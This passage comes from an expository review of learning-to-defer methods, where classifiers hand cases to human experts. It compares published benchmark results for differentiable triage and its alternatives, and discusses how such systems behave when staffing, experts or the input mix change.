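| Chest X-rays, pneumothorax | 97.8 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
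| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 89.4 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 89.4 | 91.3 |

CIFAR-K is CIFAR-10 with a simulated human who is perfect on some classes (here five) and guesses on the rest. ImageNet-16H consists of photographs with four levels of added noise.

Differentiable triage had the lowest accuracy of all seven methods on eight tasks and tied for the lowest on a ninth. It tied with three other methods for the highest accuracy on pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Identical scores from four such different methods suggest that each left all the X-rays to the radiologists.

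Differentiable triage beat the confidence comparison only on CIFAR-K, by 12.8 points. The human in CIFAR-K suits specialising because their strengths depend on the content of the image. But the confidence threshold, which doesn't specialise the classifier, did almost exactly as well there.

The results on the synthetic tasks are more surprising, because these tasks should favour specialising more than any others. Mozannar and colleagues divided the inputs with a random straight boundary. On one side, the labels follow a second straight boundary that the classifier can learn. On the other side, the labels are random, and only the human can get them right. Training on the random labels can only hurt the classifier, yet differentiable triage did worse than both methods that trained on them.

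Mozannar and colleagues blame these weak results on having single human answers instead of probabilities, which is plausible for the reasons given in the previous section. But they could have tested this explanation on two of their own datasets. The hate speech data has several annotators per tweet and CIFAR-10H has about fifty per image, but the benchmark used only one answer for each tweet or image. The comparison therefore fairly tests how differentiable triage performs when only one human answer per case is available, but it is a poor test of the method as Okati and colleagues designed it.

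RealizableSurrogate is better evidence on whether specialising helps, because it was designed for single answers. On the three tasks with simulated humans, it beat the confidence threshold by 9.7, 8.2 and 4.8 points. On the nine tasks with real human answers, it did better on four and worse on five, never by more than 1.4 points. Some of these differences are probably noise. ImageNet-16H has only 1,200 images, so each test set had about 240, and one percentage point is two or three images.

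The confidence threshold was the best of all seven methods on hate speech and on three of the four levels of ImageNet-16H. It ignores which cases the human is good or bad at, but Mozannar and colleagues set its cutoff to maximise the accuracy of the whole system on validation data, so the cutoff reflects the human's overall accuracy. That may be enough if people are fairly accurate on most of the cases where the classifier is unsure.

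RealizableSurrogate's results also don't come from specialising alone. The benchmark version mixes in the classifier's ordinary NLL on every case, in a proportion chosen on validation data. With nearly all the weight on the ordinary NLL, it behaves like a confidence threshold. The method can therefore specialise only where that helps, which differentiable triage can't do.

The loss of Madras and colleagues had the most erratic results. Its accuracy on the synthetic task with a perfect pair was 99.2%, the highest of any method, although Mozannar and colleagues write that only their own two methods got close to zero error on such data. On CIFAR-K its accuracy was 55.0%, probably because the system deferred every image. The simulated human's accuracy is also 55%, since it is right on half of the images and guesses among ten classes on the other half.

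In Mozannar and Sontag's earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, the same kind of loss failed in the opposite way, producing a system that never deferred. They explain that the network eventually fitted its training images almost perfectly, so the classifier's loss went to zero while the human's stayed the same. The classifier therefore looked better than any human on the training data, even if it would make more mistakes than the human on new images.

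Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the confidence comparison first. They suggest the integer program for small datasets where linear models are suitable, and RealizableSurrogate more broadly, especially when the model has to be small.

### Tests in the original setup

Verma and Nalisnick tested differentiable triage under conditions much closer to those it was designed for. They followed the setup of Okati and colleagues on hate speech and Galaxy Zoo, added the HAM10000 skin lesion dataset, and measured error at a range of budgets. They kept the original experimental setup for the baselines, including differentiable triage, so the problem of single answers is less likely to explain the results.

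Their one-vs-all method, which trains the classifier on every case, was competitive on all three datasets and better than the alternatives on hate speech and Galaxy Zoo. Okati and colleagues had found differentiable triage to be the best on those same two datasets. The results are plotted as curves averaged over six random seeds, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. One-vs-all also trains its rejector differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of specialising.

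In all three comparisons, the researchers' own method ranked at or near the top. This can happen without carelessness, since people usually know best how to tune the method they designed, but it makes an evaluation by researchers without a competing method more valuable.

### The causal effect of deferring

Palomba and colleagues provide such an evaluation. Their main measure is the effect of deferral, which is the human's accuracy on the deferred cases minus the classifier's.

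The gain in system accuracy from deferring equals the human's accuracy advantage over the classifier on the deferred cases, multiplied by the share of cases deferred. On the hate speech data, an advantage of 29.5 points on roughly 10% of the tweets raised the system's accuracy by about 3 points. The advantage was also large on the other datasets, except Galaxy Zoo, when the classifier kept most cases. It was 26.5 points on CIFAR-10H with a target of keeping 90% of the images, and it reached 20.9 points on chest X-rays with a target of 80%.

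The effect of deferring can differ between groups in ways an average doesn't show. On the X-rays, deferring made predictions for men up to 26.2 points more accurate, while the effect for women was smaller and not statistically significant.

When comparing specialised classifiers with ordinary ones, a larger effect of deferring doesn't necessarily mean a better system. In the previous section's example, moderators were right on 95% of the slang tweets and an ordinary classifier on 60%, so deferring those tweets had an effect of 35 points. With the specialised classifier the effect was 65 points, but only because that classifier was right on just 30% of the slang tweets, which it no longer handled. The whole system was one point more accurate, at 96% instead of 95%.

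One comparison on synthetic data favours specialising. When a system defers everything, the effect is the human's overall accuracy minus the classifier's, which was 10.7 points for differentiable triage and 13.5 for the confidence comparison. The simulated human and the test cases were the same, so the classifier from differentiable triage must have been 2.8 points more accurate over all the cases. In one region of these data the labels are coin flips, and a linear classifier may well improve by training on fewer cases from that region. Still, the most accurate system on this dataset was a different one that used a consistent surrogate loss. Palomba and colleagues also ran the implementation of differentiable triage from the twelve-task benchmark, so the single-answer problem applies here too.

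Measuring the effect directly requires the classifier's predictions on the deferred cases, which an outside auditor may not have and a system may not produce. Palomba and colleagues therefore also used regression discontinuity, which economists use to evaluate policies with a sharp cutoff. Here it compares cases just on either side of the rejector's threshold. If the classifier is right on 70% of the cases it only just keeps, and the human is right on 85% of the cases the system only just defers, the estimated effect at the threshold is 15 percentage points.

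This effect also indicates whether the threshold is in the right place. If it is positive, the human is still better on borderline cases and the system should defer more, and if it is negative, the system should defer less. At the threshold with the highest accuracy, the effect should be close to zero. On the hate speech data, with a target of keeping 90% of the tweets, it was 34.8 points, so deferring more tweets would have helped.

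The method assumes that cases just above and just below the deferral threshold are alike, so that only the switch from classifier to human can cause a jump in accuracy. This assumption could fail if people try harder when they know the system has deferred a case to them. It also failed several statistical checks on Galaxy Zoo, apparently because most of the rejector's scores were bunched around a single value. Most estimates on real data were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, partly because few test cases lie close to any one threshold.

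### Newer benchmarks

Apart from the study by Palomba and colleagues, no benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to include differentiable triage. Much of the newer work starts from an already trained classifier. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, for example, compares its method with a confidence threshold, a two-stage surrogate loss and two ways of estimating how much better the expert is. All use the same fixed classifier, so the comparison measures only the quality of the deferral rule.

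Measuring the value of specialising would require the opposite design, which keeps the rejector method fixed and changes only the classifier's training cases. The full automation baseline of Okati and colleagues comes closest, but they ran it with one network per dataset. Repeating it with networks of several sizes, and with both single and repeated human answers, would show whether the gains shrink as the classifier grows and how much of the poor result on the twelve tasks came from the missing probabilities.

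## What happens when the human or the workload changes

Mozannar and colleagues warn that a classifier trained to complement a human may have high error on the deferred cases, which can be a large part of all inputs. This does no harm while the human takes those cases, but when the allocation changes, the classifier has to handle some of them. In the synthetic experiment, a mismatched allocation more than tripled the specialised classifier's loss, to 0.0031.

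### A smaller budget

In the earlier example with equal numbers of plain abuse and community slang, moderators were right on 95% of the slang, the ordinary classifier on 95% of the abuse and 60% of the slang, and the specialised one on 97% and 30%. Suppose the system defers the slang, but there are no longer enough moderators to read it all:

| Share of slang that moderators can read | System with ordinary classifier | System with specialised classifier |
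|---|---|---|
| All | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| 90% | 93.3% | 92.8% |
| Half | 86.3% | 79.8% |
| None | 77.5% | 63.5% |

The ordinary classifier takes the lead once moderators miss more than about 7% of the slang.

The table makes specialising look slightly worse than it is because it treats all slang tweets alike. When the deferral budget shrinks, the threshold rule first returns to the classifier the cases where deferring helps least, so a small cut should do less damage than the table shows. But specialised training also leaves fewer of these borderline cases, because it widens the gap between the classifier's losses on kept and deferred cases.

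If the operator plans to cut human review capacity, they can retrain the classifier with a smaller deferral budget b, because the training data already contain labels and human answers for every case. Retraining is too slow when two moderators call in sick. With an ordinary classifier, trained on all cases, the operator only has to change the rejector's cutoff, which requires no training.

### A queue of waiting cases

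When cases queue for human review, the number the humans can take changes from one case to the next. Saketos and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 for each round a question waited. The experts finished a question in 35% of rounds, and at most eight questions could wait.

The rule is simplest for the last question of a run. If the queue is empty, the system defers when the model's chance of being right is below 69%. This threshold drops to 44% with three questions waiting and to 9% with seven. When the queue is full, the model has to answer, however unreliable it is.

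A classifier trained by hard allocation would then have to predict on cases it had stopped learning from. The experiments don't measure how much this would hurt, because they used language models with fixed answers. They show that such a rule needs a good estimate of the model's accuracy. On medical exam questions, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its sampled answers agreed. A rule that treated the level of agreement as the model's accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much excess cost as the best rule that learned the accuracies from reviews. A specialised classifier's confidence is probably no more trustworthy on the cases it left to the human, since training no longer corrects it on them.

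### A new human with other strengths

Most deferral systems learn the strengths of particular people. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital who fills in during a staff shortage. A rejector trained on someone else's answers will send this radiologist some cases that the classifier would handle better, and keep others that the radiologist would handle better.

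A new rejector fixes this only if the classifier can do the work the new person leaves to it. Suppose a new moderator is right on 98% of the abuse but only 50% of the slang, and can read half of the tweets:

| Moderator reads | System with ordinary classifier | System with specialised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Slang, as before | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| Abuse | 79.0% | 64.0% |

Switching the moderator to abuse recovers 6.5 points with the ordinary classifier but makes things worse with the specialised one, so that system also needs a new classifier.

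Tailor and colleagues proved that the ideal classifier is the same for every expert, so only the rejector has to change when the expert does. But the proof assumes that the classifier can be any function. If the classifier is restricted to a smaller set of functions, the best choice still depends on which expert is on duty.

Their rejector takes two inputs, the case and a description of the expert. The description comes from a context set, a small number of cases with that expert's answers. The rejector trains on many experts from the same population, so it learns to use a context set from someone new. One version fine-tunes a model of a typical expert on the context set. Another summarises the set with a network, and can give more weight to the examples most like the current case. For a sarcastic tweet, it would rely mainly on how the moderator had done on other sarcastic tweets.

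The simpler alternative is to model the average expert. If half of the moderators are right on 95% of the slang and the other half on 45%, the average is 70%. That is higher than the ordinary classifier's 60%, so the system would defer slang to whichever moderator was on duty. With one of the weaker moderators, accuracy on slang would be 15 points lower than if the classifier had kept it.

Tailor and colleagues tested their methods on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, and report that the methods performed well even when the experts differed more from one another. The new expert must still come from the same population as the ones in training. The methods also need training answers from many experts. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* generates most of these answers, so fewer have to be collected. A system trained on the generated answers also worked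 with experts it hadn't encountered before.

### Fine-tuning to one person

*Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning* (Raman and Yee, 2021) adapts a whole system to one individual. Raman and Yee first trained a model on many people's answers to predict when a human would be right, then trained it further on one person's answers. They used this model to fill in that person's missing answers, and trained a new classifier and rejector on the completed data with Mozannar and Sontag's loss. Because this approach also retrains the classifier, it could also suit a specialised classifier.

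In a driving simulation, the car decided when to hand control to its driver. The ten drivers differed in how much rain and darkness slowed them down. Fine-tuning shortened the average trip by 30 seconds, while knowing each driver's true averages would have shortened it by two and a half minutes.

The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. Fine-tuning helped predict when simulated experts would be right, especially those who were perfect on only a few classes, but didn't consistently make the whole system more accurate. With 11 real annotators from CIFAR-10H, even the predictions didn't consistently improve. Raman and Yee suggest that real people's strengths are subtler than those of simulated experts. Another reason may be that each real annotator provided only about 100 images for fine-tuning. Someone who is right 95% of the time would make only about five mistakes on that many images, too few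 to show much of a pattern.

### Experts who come and go

Fine-tuning and context sets both require someone to notice the change and collect new answers. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system instead learns while it runs. For each case, it receives the input and a list of the currently available experts. It picks a label or an expert, then receives feedback only on whether that choice was right. The loss leaves out absent experts, so their scores don't interfere with training.

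A system that always defers tweets with slang to a human gets no feedback on its own predictions for them. This system therefore sometimes chooses at random among the labels and moderators, so that it keeps learning about every option. If there are three labels and two available moderators, and it chooses at random 5% of the time, 3% of tweets would get a random label. That may be acceptable for tweets but would be hard to defend in a hospital.

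Dang and colleagues measured excess error against the single linear rule that would have done best in hindsight. They proved that the average excess shrinks at least as fast as the cube root of the number of cases grows, so reducing it tenfold may take a thousand times as many cases. Under a more favourable condition, a hundred times as many is enough. A single linear rule can follow a moderator who tires during a shift only if the inputs include something like the time of day.

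When the human changes, the new answers are sometimes still useful if the system corrects them. If a new moderator always scores severity 2 points too high, the squared error is 4 on every tweet, but subtracting 2 from each score removes it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns such corrections for numerical predictions. The method starts a new expert with a correction learned from all experts, then shifts weight to a personal correction if that works better. Early corrections are often poor, which can make a good expert look useless, so the method allows for this error when deciding whom to ask. On four test streams, its total of errors and fees was lower than that of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

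Each correction depends on how far the expert's answer is from the system's own prediction. If the model did badly on the deferred cases, that difference would probably be much less informative.

### A shift in the mix of inputs

The moderators' workload can also change when the share of slang tweets does. If slang grows from half to 70% of all tweets, and moderators can still read only half of all tweets, the classifier has to handle the other 20%, also slang. The system is then right 88.0% of the time with the ordinary classifier and 82.6% with the specialised one. If slang instead falls to 30%, moderators can read all of it, and the specialised system's lead grows from 1 to 1.4 percentage points.

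Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, point out that algorithms often do badly on inputs unlike their training data, and that the component that assigns cases can't easily detect this because its own training included few such inputs. They studied choices of action, such as what price to offer a customer, but the same argument applies to predicting labels.

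Their remedy is a separate detector that learns what the training inputs look like and sends anything unfamiliar to a human. They expect people to adapt better than the classifier, and cite evidence that people outperform algorithms at pricing unusual orders. For a specialised classifier, the detector should probably learn only from the cases the classifier keeps. A detector trained on the whole dataset would treat a tweet that resembles the deferred ones as familiar, even though the classifier has learned little about such tweets. Sending unfamiliar cases to moderators also takes up their time, so a burst of new slang could still overload them.

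### Asking for the classifier's opinion

A moderator who receives a difficult tweet may want to know what the classifier would have predicted, but under hard allocation the classifier stopped training on such tweets.

Showing a person even an ordinary classifier's prediction can do harm. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied the task of deciding whether an animal was present in pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The system deferred images whose classifier score fell within a middle range, which were 1,297 of about 150,000 test images. The classifier was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and would have been right on 57.7% of those it deferred.

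The researchers recruited 198 people online and asked each to judge 80 deferred images. Participants got no message for 20 of the images. For 20 others they were told that the system had deferred, for 20 they were told what the classifier had predicted, and for the last 20 they were told both. By design, the classifier was right on exactly half of the 80 images.

Showing people the classifier's prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When they were not told about deferral, seeing the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on images the classifier got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it got wrong. Bondi and colleagues explain that people already tended to agree with the classifier when it was right, so correct predictions could change fewer answers.

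If those two effects held for other sets of images, showing the prediction would help only if the classifier was right on more than about 63% of the deferred cases. The Serengeti classifier wouldn't have reached that on its full set of deferred images, even though nobody had trained it to neglect them. So specialised training may do little to reduce the benefit of showing predictions when the system defers the cases that are hardest for the classifier. It could do more harm when the classifier would have been right on, say, 80% of the deferred cases and the human on 90%, because it could then spoil predictions that would have helped the human.

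### How people respond to deferral

In the same experiment, people were right 61.9% of the time when they learned only that the system had deferred, and 58.4% of the time when they got no message. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message as a sign that the image was difficult, so they concentrated harder. The researchers don't expect the result to hold for every dataset or level of expertise.

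Benchmarks that replay recorded answers can't detect such effects. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, note that methods that learn people's strengths had been tested only on simulated answers or on answers people gave when no AI was involved. If people do better or worse once a system defers to them, the recorded human loss is wrong. With an ordinary classifier, this error misleads only the rejector, but under hard allocation it also changes which cases the classifier trains on.

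Hemmer and colleagues ran an experiment with 196 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. The system used the confidence comparison to decide which images to defer. One group received deferred images and knew they were deferred, a second received them without knowing, and a third received random images from the test set. The first two groups were more accurate and more satisfied with the task than the third. The researchers attribute this to self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do the task well.

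The system had picked images it predicted people would get right, so their higher accuracy doesn't show that they tried harder. Comparing the two groups given deferred images is a better test, and knowing about the deferral made no difference to their accuracy or satisfaction.

This seems to conflict with the Serengeti result, but the two studies had different designs. The Serengeti participants got different messages on different images, so a deferral message could mark an image as unusually hard. In the other study, each participant either knew that all the images were deferred or didn't know that any were. The Serengeti system also didn't account for what people were good at, and its deferred images were hard for people too.

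It may also matter who decides which cases to hand over. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found that people and an AI together could outperform the AI alone, but only when the AI made that choice. Letting people hand cases to the AI didn't improve the combined result. It is therefore risky to rely on the moderators, instead of a good rejector, to work out when to trust a specialised classifier.

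### Keeping every case in the loss

The most direct remedy for high error on deferred cases is to train on them after all, as the benchmark version of RealizableSurrogate does. Its full loss is

L = −α · log(system's share) − (1 − α) · log p_y

The system's share is the fraction inside the logarithm of the original loss, and p_y is the probability of the true label among the labels, excluding the defer option. The earlier hate speech tweet had a defer score of 96. The moderator got it right, and the classifier would have called it "offensive". With α = 1, the loss on this tweet is only 0.03. With α = 0.5, the loss is 0.71, nearly all from the second term, and it falls as the classifier learns the right label.

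Mozannar and colleagues also varied α. The human's accuracy on the deferred cases was lowest with a small α, when the system works like a confidence threshold. As α approached 1, the system adapted better to the human's strengths. They plotted the system's accuracy, the accuracy on kept and deferred cases, and the coverage. But the accuracy on deferred cases was the human's, so the plots don't show how much the extra term improves the classifier on those cases.

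Geifman and El-Yaniv's *SelectiveNet* (2019) used a similar idea earlier, for classifiers that can decline to predict but have no human to defer to. It is a neural network with three outputs that share most of their layers. One predicts the label, one decides whether to accept the prediction, and an auxiliary output makes predictions only during training. The training loss is a weighted sum of the loss on the accepted cases and the auxiliary output's loss. According to *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023), without the auxiliary output the network concentrates on the accepted cases before it has learned good basic features, and overfits them.

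The extra term in Mozannar and colleagues' loss trains the same label scores that the system uses later, so it should improve the classifier on returned cases. But it also pulls a simple classifier back towards a compromise between the cases it keeps and the cases it defers. In *SelectiveNet*, the shared layers learn from every case while the main output can still specialise. This uses the data better but doesn't make the main output reliable on the cases it rejects. An operator could keep the auxiliary output after training and use it when no human is available.

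### When the human is a permanent part of the system

Those who favour specialising the classifier can reply that many of these failures never arise in a stable system. If the same specialists are always available to review every deferred case, the classifier's errors on those cases don't affect any decision. Penalising those errors would devote a small model's limited capacity to predictions that nobody will use.

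This is a good argument, but besides a permanent human, it requires that the rejector keep sending the right cases and that the mix of inputs stay within what the humans can handle. In the tweet example, specialising gains one percentage point over an ordinary classifier when all of these conditions hold, but loses 14 points on a day without moderators. It is therefore better on average only if such days are rarer than about one in 15.

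An operator can avoid most of this risk by keeping an ordinary classifier in reserve. The specialised classifier predicts on the cases the rejector keeps, and the ordinary one takes any deferred cases the moderators can't reach. In the table of shrinking budgets, this combination is one point more accurate than the ordinary classifier alone at every level of staffing. The reserve classifier doesn't help with cases the rejector wrongly keeps, since those still go to the specialised one. The operator also has to store and maintain two models, and if there is room for two, a single larger classifier might fit all the cases well enough to make specialising unnecessary.
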